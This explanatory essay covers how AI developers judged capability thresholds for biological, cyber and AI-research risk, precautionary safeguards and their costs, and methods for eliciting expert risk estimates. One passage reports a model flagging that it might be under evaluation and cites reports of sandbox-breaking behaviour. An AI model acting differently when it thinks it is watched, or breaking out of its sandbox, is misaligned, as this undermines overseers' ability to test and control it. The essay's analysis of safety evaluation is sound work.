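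The new wording soon made a difference. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as the most capable model it had ever trained. It judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. That help would have met one of the two conditions in the old wording (the other was the scale of the damage), but it doesn't amount to replacing an expert.

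For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short, and said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned mainly by comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic "considered disqualifying for CB-2". This is a good form of argument because one missing skill can outweigh any number of high scores if an attacker needs that skill. Critics can also test it, and Anthropic would need a new argument for a later model without those weaknesses.

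Anthropic published more detail about Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. The company gave teams two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants working on each. Thirteen in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

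The quality of the work was less impressive. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2.

The model saved a lot of time but didn't produce plans that experts thought would work. Since CB-2 is about replacing experts, Anthropic had reason to give the second finding more weight. Thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would count as a warning, readers could judge the next model by that standard instead of having to wait for Anthropic's next argument.

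### A survey in place of a test

In February 2026, Anthropic gave its verdict on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

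If 17 per cent of the relevant staff believed that the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A larger survey would make that less likely, but it would only measure more precisely what staff believe. They use the same model and talk to one another, so their answers are far from 16 independent measurements of what it can do. If they all overlooked some way of using it, surveying more of them wouldn't help.

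The survey still had one advantage over the tests. Its respondents knew what a junior researcher does all day, including work that no test covers, and had watched the model attempt much of it. But they also worked for the company whose release of the model depended on their answers. An outside panel with access to the same logs of everyday work would have been less exposed to that pressure, but also less familiar with the job.

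In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose, but warned that the company's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a stronger model.

### OpenAI's November verdicts

In November 2026, OpenAI reached separate verdicts on two models in each of three risk areas. It judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, but Sol did not. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first public model to meet that threshold.

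Thezvi lists five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model must find the cause of a failed OpenAI experiment from its code and logs. In another, it must write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. The other three are training a small language model more quickly, improving an already trained model on a fixed budget, and building a machine-learning system from competition data. He thinks these tests are too few to give a good picture on their own, but good enough when combined with what staff have learned from using the model. The models Astra and Sol scored very close together on OpenAI's own index of general capability, but several other tests showed substantial differences. A committee that looked only at the index would have struggled to justify giving the two models different designations.

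The cyber verdict was easier, because OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Outside testers disagreed about how much the new model had improved. The AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Neither finding could have raised the designation, because Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two levels and the scheme doesn't measure how far a model exceeds a threshold.

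GPT-5.6 had been harder to place in July. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two models in the family, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. It therefore kept them at High. As with Anthropic's disqualifying weaknesses, one missing ability decided the verdict, so the verdict's reliability depends on how well testers tried to elicit that ability.

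### Anthropic's two answers on AI research

Anthropic's most disputed verdict on Mythos 5.2 concerned AI research. By then a model could reach the threshold either by fully automating Anthropic's research or by doubling its pace, and the dispute was over the second criterion. METR, which tested an early version of the model, was uncertain but thought full automation unlikely.

Anthropic concluded that the model did not double its rate of progress. Thezvi replied that the evidence was too close to call. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, though this was for a later internal model. Thezvi also cites a more precise estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Analysts refitted the underlying trend 100 times, and the factor was 2 or more in 32 of the refits.

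These numbers support Anthropic if the threshold applies only once a model has probably crossed it, and thezvi if Anthropic must first rule out a crossing. If we treat 32 per cent as a rough probability that the model had crossed the threshold, a developer that considered a miss more than about twice as bad as a false alarm would minimise expected loss by acting as though it had. Most people who worry about runaway AI development would put the ratio far higher. Anthropic had not published a ratio, so both sides could cite the same estimate.

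Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 flagged more often than any other recent Claude model that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic conceded that this made the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

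The day after the release, Anthropic updated the document it had filed for its stock-market listing to say that it had met the AI research threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a specified acceleration, and Anthropic wrote that it had decided "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible, because the system card was about one model and the filing was about the company's overall progress. But anyone who had read only the system card would have believed that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

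## What do developers do when tests cannot rule a capability out?

If tests cannot rule a capability out, a developer can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as having reached a capability threshold although the tests have not shown that it has. The developer can then release the model with the safeguards it would need if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI made several of these designations between May 2025 and February 2026.

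What developers do when tests cannot rule a capability out depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose experts put the probability that a model could seriously help a novice attacker at 5 per cent. Two developers could accept that estimate and still act differently. One that adds safeguards only when a model has been shown to be dangerous would release this model without them, while one that adds safeguards unless a model has been shown to be safe would include them.

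Anthropic summarised its 2025 policy as requiring the company to apply stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Someone still has to decide how far is sufficient, which depends on how much worse it would be to miss a dangerous capability than to apply protections a model doesn't need.

### Claude Opus 4

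Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The threshold for these was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Much of the evidence came from a human uplift trial on planning a biological attack. Anthropic had argued that quizzes were not enough, and that a test should compare the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative.

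Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. (This was a different trial from the one in which experts wrote protocols and Anthropic looked for a doubling of the score.)

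Anthropic reported that the internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average, the group with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The uplift over the internet-only group was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out.

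A rough calculation supports that judgment. Anthropic gave the averages as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13 per cent. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 limit. The same calculation for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, gives about 1.2 to 2.5, all below the limit.

With this control group, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that a model was over the upper limit. That limit was a fivefold uplift, and the control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, also could not be met if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75.

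The other results were mixed. For two long virology tasks done on a computer, Anthropic would rule out concern if a model scored below 50 per cent and treat a score above 80 per cent as a sign that it had crossed the threshold. Scores in between needed further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 per cent. Sonnet 4's scores, 55 and 63.5 per cent, were both in the uncertain range, yet Anthropic still cleared it. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the indicative threshold of 27 and one fewer than an older Claude model. Anthropic considered the marking of that test unreliable.

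Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They had no pass mark and instead wrote a report on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant's plan in the uplift trial also had critical failures. So there was good evidence that Opus 4 was more useful than earlier models, but much weaker evidence that it was useful enough to require ASL-3 safeguards.

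Anthropic had also begun to move towards the stronger safeguards before it had these results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start improving them early. The test results were therefore not the only reason for the decision, though they gave Anthropic no cause to reverse it.

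The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also tightened protection against theft of the model's weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, credited Anthropic as the only one of seven to have run a human uplift trial. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, was more sceptical and asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision. It pointed out that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. That is one reason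 Anthropic had to rely so heavily on a small trial and the impressions of specialists.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability for biological and chemical weapons, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

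OpenAI's previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that recent improvements, though each might look minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids clearing every model just because it is only slightly better than the last. But it would have applied almost as well to the previous model, so OpenAI had to use judgment to choose the release at which to act.

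Fortune (2025) had already reported in June that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High.

The test scores alone would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI had to choose which comparisons mattered. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert's 42 per cent. On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 per cent but not the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80 per cent.

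SecureBio found a clearer gain on work that depended on finding and combining sources. The agent answered four of ten very difficult biology questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Because SecureBio had picked questions that relied on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, the comparison shows that the agent had a new strength, but not how much better it was overall.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each using a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI's threshold was about help for novices, but the strongest evidence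 of uplift was for people with more experience. However, OpenAI had identified help for experts as a second route to harm and designed safeguards against it.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only high-level answers on sensitive biology. Another AI system checked every conversation for content about biology and passed any it found to a second system, which decided whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI also banned users who tried to get help with biological weapons and was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

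NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification a "significant step" in *Risky Business*. The newsletter Transformer, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), said the public was relying on the good graces of AI companies. These reactions are compatible, because OpenAI acted before it had proof and nobody outside the company could have made it do so. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to act. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, noted that the launch came amid growing competition to build AI agents.

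### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same designation in almost the same words. This is puzzling because the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High designation.

GPT-5 scored 41.4 per cent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and o3 scored 42.0 per cent. GPT-5 was slightly behind on two other tests and slightly ahead on a fourth. SecureBio's specialists probed versions of both models without safeguards and found them broadly similar. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on OpenAI's new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

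OpenAI compared its decision on GPT-5 with its earlier decision on ChatGPT agent. If it had judged GPT-5 only by its difference from o3, it would have had little reason to designate the model High, so the choice of predecessor could have decided the designation.

On two SecureBio tests, the version of GPT-5 without safeguards scored lower than the ordinary version (42.9 against 53.7 per cent on one of them). The training that removes refusals may have made the model slightly worse at biology. If so, results from such a version could understate what an attacker might get from the ordinary model by getting around its refusals. With its safeguards in place, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests.

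### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI prepared for the cyber threshold before any model reached it. In December, Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported that the company was planning as if its new models could pose a "high" risk and would set up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from beginning to end. The model solved about 78 per cent of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 67 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI added monitoring and redirected some risky-looking requests to a less capable model. Security professionals could apply for trusted access.

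The designation led to a dispute over which safeguards it required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework prescribed at High. OpenAI rejected the allegation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Whoever was right, a company that designates a model as a precaution can end up with legal obligations that it would have avoided by waiting for proof, which gives other companies a reason to wait.

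GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer being unable to rule a capability out and later finding that the model had it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. That level applies even during development, so the uncertainty affected work on the model immediately. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, after further tests led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had reached the level, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

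OpenAI's public explanation of the change was general, so outsiders can't easily tell which result was decisive. The change took only 25 days, which would be hard to imagine in biology, where testers can't stage a realistic attack. A precautionary designation in cybersecurity may therefore last only until the next round of tests, while in biology tests may never confirm the capability or rule it out.

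### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to act one step earlier, through its alert thresholds, which a model can cross before it reaches the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind said revisions in the following months could reach the critical level, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released it with additional safeguards.

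An alert lets a company prepare without claiming that a model is already dangerous, but it also lets the company postpone deciding whether it is. OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary designations triggered all the safeguards for the relevant threshold, while Google DeepMind decides case by case how to respond to an alert. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind in July 2025, so the company had no such evidence to help judge how close a model was to the critical level.

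### The costs of precaution

The most direct harm is to people with legitimate questions. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask for the same information, and a classifier based only on the conversation can't always distinguish them.

OpenAI reported that the second of ChatGPT agent's monitoring systems caught 84 per cent of the dangerous conversations in a set of difficult examples (its recall). Its precision was 65 per cent, so about a third of the conversations it flagged were harmless. OpenAI had favoured recall over precision and accepted that the safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses".

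In ordinary use, where few people are planning an attack, a much higher share of the conversations a monitor blocks could be harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations about biology are dangerous, and the monitor blocks 84 of them but also 1 per cent of the harmless ones. (The 100 and the 1 per cent are invented.) It would block 999 harmless conversations, about 92 per cent of all those it blocked. This may still be justified if one of the 84 would otherwise have led to an attack, but the people wrongly blocked are mostly researchers and students.

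Anthropic and OpenAI try to reduce this problem by giving exemptions to vetted users. Anthropic looked for an established relationship, evidence that the organisation was legitimate, basic security and a record of following its rules. A university laboratory could probably meet these conditions, but a student or an independent researcher would find it harder.

A precautionary designation is also hard to reverse. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them if it did not. Removing them would have required ruling out the capability, which the tests had failed to do. Newer models were meanwhile becoming more capable, so there was little reason to spend months clearing an old one. A designation can also pass to a successor even when the test results have barely changed, as the case of GPT-5 suggests.

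Developers also have an incentive to keep safeguards, because they could be blamed for a catastrophe if they removed a necessary one, while keeping an unnecessary one only slightly annoys many users. This may be a sensible reason to keep them, but it means that the fact that a safeguard is still in place is weak evidence that anyone has recently checked whether it is needed.

### The reported downgrade of GPT-5

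The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's risk rating for GPT-5. OpenAI flagged the model internally as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

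It is unclear what OpenAI changed. The Decoder mentions only a "risk rating", which could mean the formal designation or an internal estimate of the danger. OpenAI still publicly treated GPT-5.1, released that November, as High for biology and chemistry, which makes it less likely that the company had withdrawn the designation altogether. The change would matter much less if OpenAI had lowered an internal estimate but kept its safeguards than if it had loosened the safeguards.

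According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's report on the same *WSJ* article, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could hurt people, evaluates every model for safety before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. She also said that OpenAI notifies the authorities when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others. In these remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's rating.

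The Journal's account included evidence from actual use, which pre-release tests can't provide. Hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons and poisons, and experts who reviewed the conversations considered some of the answers dangerously accurate. But ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, and it isn't clear how many of these users meant harm and how many were testing the chatbot's limits. The conversations are good evidence that the safeguards sometimes failed, but weaker evidence about whether the model could take a novice through a whole attack, which is what the High threshold concerns.

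If the account is right, outsiders learned less about the downgrade than about the original designation. OpenAI announced the precautionary designation, with its reasons, on the day it released GPT-5, but the public learned of the reported downgrade from a newspaper most of a year later. There can be good reasons to lower a rating, such as a better test or a mistake in the old one, but nobody outside the company could assess them.

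### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Longer studies might settle the question, but newer models would be available by the time they finished.

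Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also help persuade governments and competitors to act if a model clearly crossed one. A precautionary designation is less persuasive. Being unable to rule out a capability may be a good reason for a company to protect its own model, but a competitor can reply that nobody has shown any danger.

Thresholds that describe the whole harmful activity make the ambiguity worse. Showing that a model has crossed such a threshold requires evidence about every important step, much of it unethical to collect, while a developer can argue that the model hasn't crossed it by pointing to one step it does badly. A developer can conclude in good faith that a model falls short of the threshold and still apply safeguards, as Anthropic did after finding that Mythos 5 fell short of its upper biological threshold, CB-2. Those safeguards then depend on the company's discretion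 rather than on a prior commitment.

One proposed remedy is to add warning levels below the main thresholds. Each would cover a single bottleneck and use a measure such as how long a task takes with the model or how often a person has to correct it. The company would announce beforehand which safeguards each result would trigger. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and the company would have to explain why if it did not act.

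The proposal would make decisions easier to check, but someone would still have to choose the levels, and each would have borderline cases. The Opus 4 trial shows that a fixed rule can also be less cautious than the people it replaces. The model scored 2.53, below the acceptable limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set, so a company that followed only the limit would have counted the trial as a reason to leave out the safeguards.

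A better rule might use the upper end of the confidence interval, which was about 3.6 on the rough calculation above. The trial would then have triggered the safeguards without anyone having to overrule the result. The rule would also give the developer a reason to run larger trials. With the same averages and spread of scores, each group would have needed more than a hundred people, instead of eight to ten, to bring the upper end below 2.8. Someone would still have to choose the limit and the confidence level, but a developer could no longer clear a model more easily by testing it on fewer people.

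## Can expert opinion about AI risk be collected and checked systematically?

Developers have often reported expert opinion as a single verdict or a headcount. For example, OpenAI published one joint judgment from its two pandemic specialists, and Anthropic counted how many of 16 employees thought a model could replace a junior researcher. In structured expert elicitation, a more formal method, the organiser gets a numerical estimate with an uncertainty range from each expert, records every answer, and combines them by a fixed rule.

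Safety engineers use expert judgment to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

### From separate guesses to a group estimate

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Every expert gets the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and why some members differ. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle or the planned rounds are over. Because nobody knows who wrote what, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can change position without embarrassment. A three-round study usually takes three to four months.

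The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant in which experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's answers as a group and make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the organiser doesn't press for agreement.

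Under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. People asked directly for a 90 per cent range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce this. The organiser can then convert every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 40 per cent and 60 per cent confidence. To get a 90 per cent range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50 per cent.

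### What extra rounds change

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how vulnerable various groups were and who was responsible for dealing with it. They also divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own answers.

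Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as a consensus if at least 90 per cent were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent matched the median exactly. Experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, since "extremely vulnerable" is the top score and ratings can differ from it in only one direction.

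Extra rounds can remove disagreements that arise because experts read a definition differently, but they do less to resolve others. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" these remaining disagreements. They think the experts' differences over vulnerability are mostly factual, so better evidence could settle them, while those over responsibility are mostly about values. On severity, the experts differed most over how likely catastrophe is.

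Experts' numbers usually move closer together between rounds. In a smaller study that Lorenz and Fritz analysed, nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, and a measure of the spread in their answers fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts might have learned something, or they might only have preferred not to stand out. In the larger study, 58 of the 272 participants didn't complete all three rounds. If dissenters were more likely to drop out, agreement would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

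In their final severity estimates, the experts gave an average 21 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5 per cent). The study defined "catastrophic" broadly, covering more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights. The interval describes how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts, but it does not account for the possibility that they are all wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

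### Weighting experts by their record

Agreement between experts is a poor check on their accuracy, so Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed testing the experts. In his classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer the questions of interest as well as "seed questions" from their field. The organiser knows the answers to these seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other answers get.

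For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's uncertainty is accurate, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5 per cent of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45 per cent of the time, between the 50th and the 95th another 45 per cent, and above the 95th the last 5 per cent. Call these expected shares $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$ and the shares that actually occur over $N$ seed questions $s$. The gap between them is

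$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where a band with no true answers adds nothing. The calibration score turns this gap into a probability:

$$C = 1 - F\big(2N \cdot I(s,p)\big)$$

$F$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is an implausible explanation for the expert's poor performance.

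An expert could be well calibrated simply by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards precision. For one question it is

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the whole plausible range that band $i$ takes up. An expert who concentrates most of the probability in a small part of the range scores high, and one whose answers amount to "it could be anything" scores zero. The organiser averages $K$ over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and an expert whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight at all.

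For example, suppose three experts answer ten seed questions whose answers could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 100. All three always give 50 as their median and differ only in how wide they make their ranges. The cut-off for calibration is 0.05.

| Expert | 5th to 95th percentile | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 to 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% |
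| Ben | 20 to 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 21% |
| Carla | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |

Carla is by far the most precise, but six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, when only one should have. Ben is well calibrated but vague. The organiser then asks how likely an attacker with a certain AI model would be to complete a difficult step, a question with no known answer. Ana's average estimate is 20 per cent, Ben's is 35 and Carla's is 60. The combined estimate is about 38 per cent with equal weights and about 23 per cent with performance weights.

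With only ten questions, a change to one can noticeably affect the result. If the true answer to one question had been 25 instead of 60, Ana's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31 and her weight from 79 to 62 per cent, raising the combined estimate to about 26 per cent.

### Does weighting help?

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights from 80 per cent of each study's seed questions, tested the combined estimates on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies when scored by calibration multiplied by information. If the two were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about once in a thousand times.

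The advantage of performance weighting came from precision. On questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, the performance-weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though less well calibrated. That is a good trade for many engineering decisions, but it is less attractive when the main worry is a rare catastrophe, because narrower ranges may leave out the outcome people are trying to guard against.

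In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that Cooke's method had no reliable advantage over equal weights in the 14 studies he checked. He left out one seed question at a time and tested the estimates on it. Cooke replied that this was unfair to his method, since leaving out a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it, and the estimates are then tested on that question. Colson and Cooke's larger splits reduce this problem. Their study is the better evidence, although Cooke invented the method.

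Weighting experts by performance also makes little difference in some studies. Lorenz and Fritz discuss a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea levels in which 22 specialists answered under Cooke's protocol. In their comparison for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one.

A harder objection is that seed questions should require the same kind of judgment as the real question, and someone has to decide whether they do. Ten questions about laboratory success rates might show which experts understand laboratories without showing which of them understand terrorists. Ten questions also can't show whether an expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100, because an event with either probability is unlikely to occur in so small a set.

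### From benchmark tasks to cyber risk

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has used the IDEA protocol to connect test scores with expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model multiplies the same factors as Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, except that it splits the yearly number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

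The experts see a task from a cyber benchmark and imagine that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete one step of an attack. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a rough curve relating test performance to risk. Most tasks come from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

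The work adds up quickly. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten quantities that AI might change, and the experts must estimate each for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of the four numbers that IDEA requires, plus a reason, and there are two rounds, so one expert supplies up to 400 numbers for a single kind of attack. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. (They are the nine whose estimates moved closer together between rounds.)

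The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent. The group average doesn't show that one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, or that another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

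SaferAI had no seed questions, so it tested the experts' coherence instead. It checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. The test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a confident outlier may be right.

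A better check is to put the same questions to a second panel. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels estimated how likely someone would be to succeed in developing malware with the help of models of different ability, given a 25 per cent chance without a model. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Both panels thought stronger models meant more risk, but with a limit of, say, 50 per cent, they could have reached opposite decisions about the same model.

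To combine the answers, SaferAI's software picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Multiplying the experts' averages instead would, as with the skilled and unskilled groups of attackers, understate the total if the experts who expect more attacks also expect more of them to succeed.

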